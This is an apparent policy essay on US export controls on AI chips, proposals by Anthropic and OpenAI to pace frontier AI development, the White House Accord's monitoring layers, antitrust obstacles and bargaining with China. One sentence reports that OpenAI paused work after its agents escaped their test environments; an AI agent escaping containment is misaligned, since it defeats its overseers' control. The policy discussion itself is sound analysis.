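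The controls were still in place. The second essay describes the plan as pursuing coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and the labs may have felt able to discuss pacing because America had so much more compute than China. A lab can also publicly support a slowdown without committing to one. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and a leader can gain from a rule that preserves each lab's current position.

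Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, was more specific. He asked Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to set a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much stronger model to improve its future models. He also tied pacing more closely to denial. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supported three bills to tighten the controls: the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. On China, according to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

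Lifland's estimates suggest that the present lead could already be long enough for most of this. If the waiting period started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. These figures are uncertain, but they are no larger than most estimates of the Chinese lag. So the first steps do not seem to require tighter controls, though tighter controls would matter more for a longer slowdown.

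Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks again accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would favour it, and called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. That charge is about Anthropic's motives at home, so a longer lead over China would not answer it.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

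OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The labs would raise the limits only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for the next level.

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and a better model has a lower one. Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable,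 that labs could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error instead of by predicting text.

The two companies went from a proposal to published figures in four days, which is quick for rivals competing for first place. They disagreed about measurement, and chip exports played no part in the dispute. A workable limit would eventually have to account for China, though. Anyone can run an open-weight model and measure its perplexity, so outsiders could check Moonshot's published models more easily than OpenAI's closed ones, but they could not check a model that either lab did not release.

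### The White House Accord

The labs did sign one agreement in 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and a board committee oversees everyone involved.

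The accord has no legal force. Basu reports that Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves, while Amodei described it as only "a start". None of the four layers limits how fast a lab may develop its models or how much compute it may use. In Gan's race model, audits of this kind do not change each lab's reason to hurry.

The accord may still make a later agreement easier. The companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord allows for its measures to become law. An outside auditor could also provide some of the openness that helps firms pace themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the companies let the auditor report on research as well as safeguards.

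Mascellino and Basu both link the accord to the summer's AI incidents. The controls do not seem to have helped bring it about, because its terms do not depend on what Chinese labs do and the American labs signed it before the November tightening. The controls did not prevent it either. If a protected market had made the American labs too hostile to cooperate, they probably would not have signed it, although signing a document that requires so little of them is a weak sign of trust.

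### Delays by single labs

Anthropic has also slowed a little on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks. Anthropic used the time mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

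Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. His comparison with other American companies is a useful sign of how a lab judges what it loses by being cautious. Six weeks is about as long as the lead that separates the top two, and by that standard a longer lead over China would not have made the delay any less substantial.

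The effect on danger may be much smaller than the commercial cost. Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, but suspects that this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of most white-collar work by about four.

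Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the rule on remote access took effect. One of the main reasons for the delay was to protect the model's weights. This counts against the explanation that the timing alone might suggest, that a leading lab took more care because the government had held China back. Labs that cannot buy enough chips have more to gain from stealing a finished model, so tighter controls may force American labs to spend more time on security. A delay for that reason would be a response to the risk of Chinese theft rather than to the speed of Chinese development.

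Anthropic's position at home is a simpler explanation. It was one of the two leading labs and had just raised about $81 billion in a record stock-market flotation. A lead may well permit caution, as supporters of controls believe, but the relevant lead could be Anthropic's over OpenAI. Chip controls cannot give every American lab a lead over the others.

OpenAI's pauses had a different cause, as they followed incidents in which its own agents escaped from their test environments. A lab's decision to stop because something has gone wrong shows little about what it would do when nothing has gone wrong and it has a comfortable lead.

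### Antitrust law

The law may prevent American labs from making a pacing agreement even if they all want one. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and courts treat a deal to limit output as one of the clearest violations.

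Safety is a weak defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. Companies may, however, jointly ask the government for a law that limits what they do. Amodei's request for legislation therefore carries much less legal risk than a private promise among labs to train more slowly.

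The first lawsuit came within a week of the September essay. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

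Export controls could make these legal problems worse, though they did not cause them. In the cartel example, an agreement between the two home labs raises the price from 40 to 46.7 when customers can turn to an equally good foreign lab. If the government has shut the foreign lab out, the same agreement raises the price from 46.7 to 60. A strict control thus makes such an agreement more profitable for the labs and more harmful to their customers, which would worry a judge. A pacing agreement need not reduce sales of existing models, so labs could limit the harm by restricting only research. They would still have to convince a court that slower research did not itself harm customers.

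A law would solve more of the problem than an exemption. If Congress set the waiting period, labs would not have to make agreements with competitors, and a lab that cheated would face a penalty. Opponents of the law would probably raise China as an objection again.

### Controls as a bargaining tool

If the US lead over China is too short to give developers time to make AI safe, China has to be part of the agreement. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), by the foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands, makes serious pacing conditional on China showing restraint too. The difficulty is giving Beijing a reason to accept.

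Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written with Simon Goldstein for the legal site Lawfare, starts from the claim that China will never sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI development in order to obtain a deal that binds both countries. Some invented figures show why the threat and the terms both matter:

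| China's choice | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Race with free access to American chips | 50 |
| Sign a deal that lifts the controls and lets it draw level | 40 |
| Race under the controls | 20 |
| Sign a deal that keeps it in second place | 15 |

Without controls, China prefers racing to any deal. With controls, it would accept a deal that lets it catch up, but not one that keeps it in second place. A government that lifted the controls before negotiating would therefore lose its leverage, but if it refused ever to lift them, China would gain too little from a deal to sign one.

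This is hard to reconcile with the case for a longer lead. Anthropic expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead, and it wants to keep a lead of 12 to 24 months. But if Salib and Goldstein are right about Beijing, the United States would have to offer to trade away at least part of that lead.

This kind of leverage also weakens over time. Once Chinese factories can make enough good chips, racing under the controls might be worth 45 to China instead of 20, and China would turn down even the better deal. Anthropic considers this unlikely to happen soon. If Anthropic is wrong, the United States has more to gain from bargaining now than in three years.

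### Why Beijing might refuse anyway

China has already bargained over export controls, though not over AI safety. It eased its rare-earth controls in return for the US suspending the Affiliates Rule. This shows that Beijing will make a deal when the terms suit it. It also shows that China can apply pressure of its own, so the US has to use part of its leverage to offset China's.

Other concessions gained less. According to Rhodium Group, the Trump administration presented the return of the H20 in 2025 as a bargaining chip, and the move was also a sign that China's pressure over critical minerals had worked. When Washington offered the H200 that December, The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the United States had received little in return for chips China did not even want. Beijing later limited H200 imports,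 which supports this view, and access to a chip that the Chinese government is keeping out gives it little reason to sign a treaty.

The language surrounding the controls may also hinder agreement. The Decoder described an earlier essay by Amodei as Cold War logic because it presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that use export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz supports the controls but doubts that such adversarial talk leads to good outcomes. Chinese officials who read that America means to keep a commanding lead have reason to see a proposal to pace AI development as another way to hold them back.

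An agreement to limit research compute would be difficult to verify in practice because each country would have to declare its chips. China would have to reveal chips that smugglers had brought in or that its companies rented abroad through intermediaries, and American officials could then use the list to close those routes. Beijing would probably want an amnesty first. However, the tracking that some bills in Congress would require could later help inspectors verify a deal, at least for new American chips.

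The US and Chinese governments have reached narrow agreements while the controls were in force. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* treats this brief, non-binding statement as a foundation to build on. In September 2026, Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. During Xi's state visit that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei's second essay applauds. The controls evidently do not rule out cooperation. But a hotline slows neither side, so it is little evidence of whether China would accept a limit.

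In November the United States tightened the controls days before Trump was due to meet Xi again. The new rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards (Wang, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). That discretion could be useful in a negotiation, since officials can relax or tighten such a rule without writing a new one. After the meeting Trump said that the two countries were discussing a "very comprehensive deal" (The News International, *Trump says only older US chips should go to China*, 2026). He also said that only older chips should go to China, and that he would not mind if none did.
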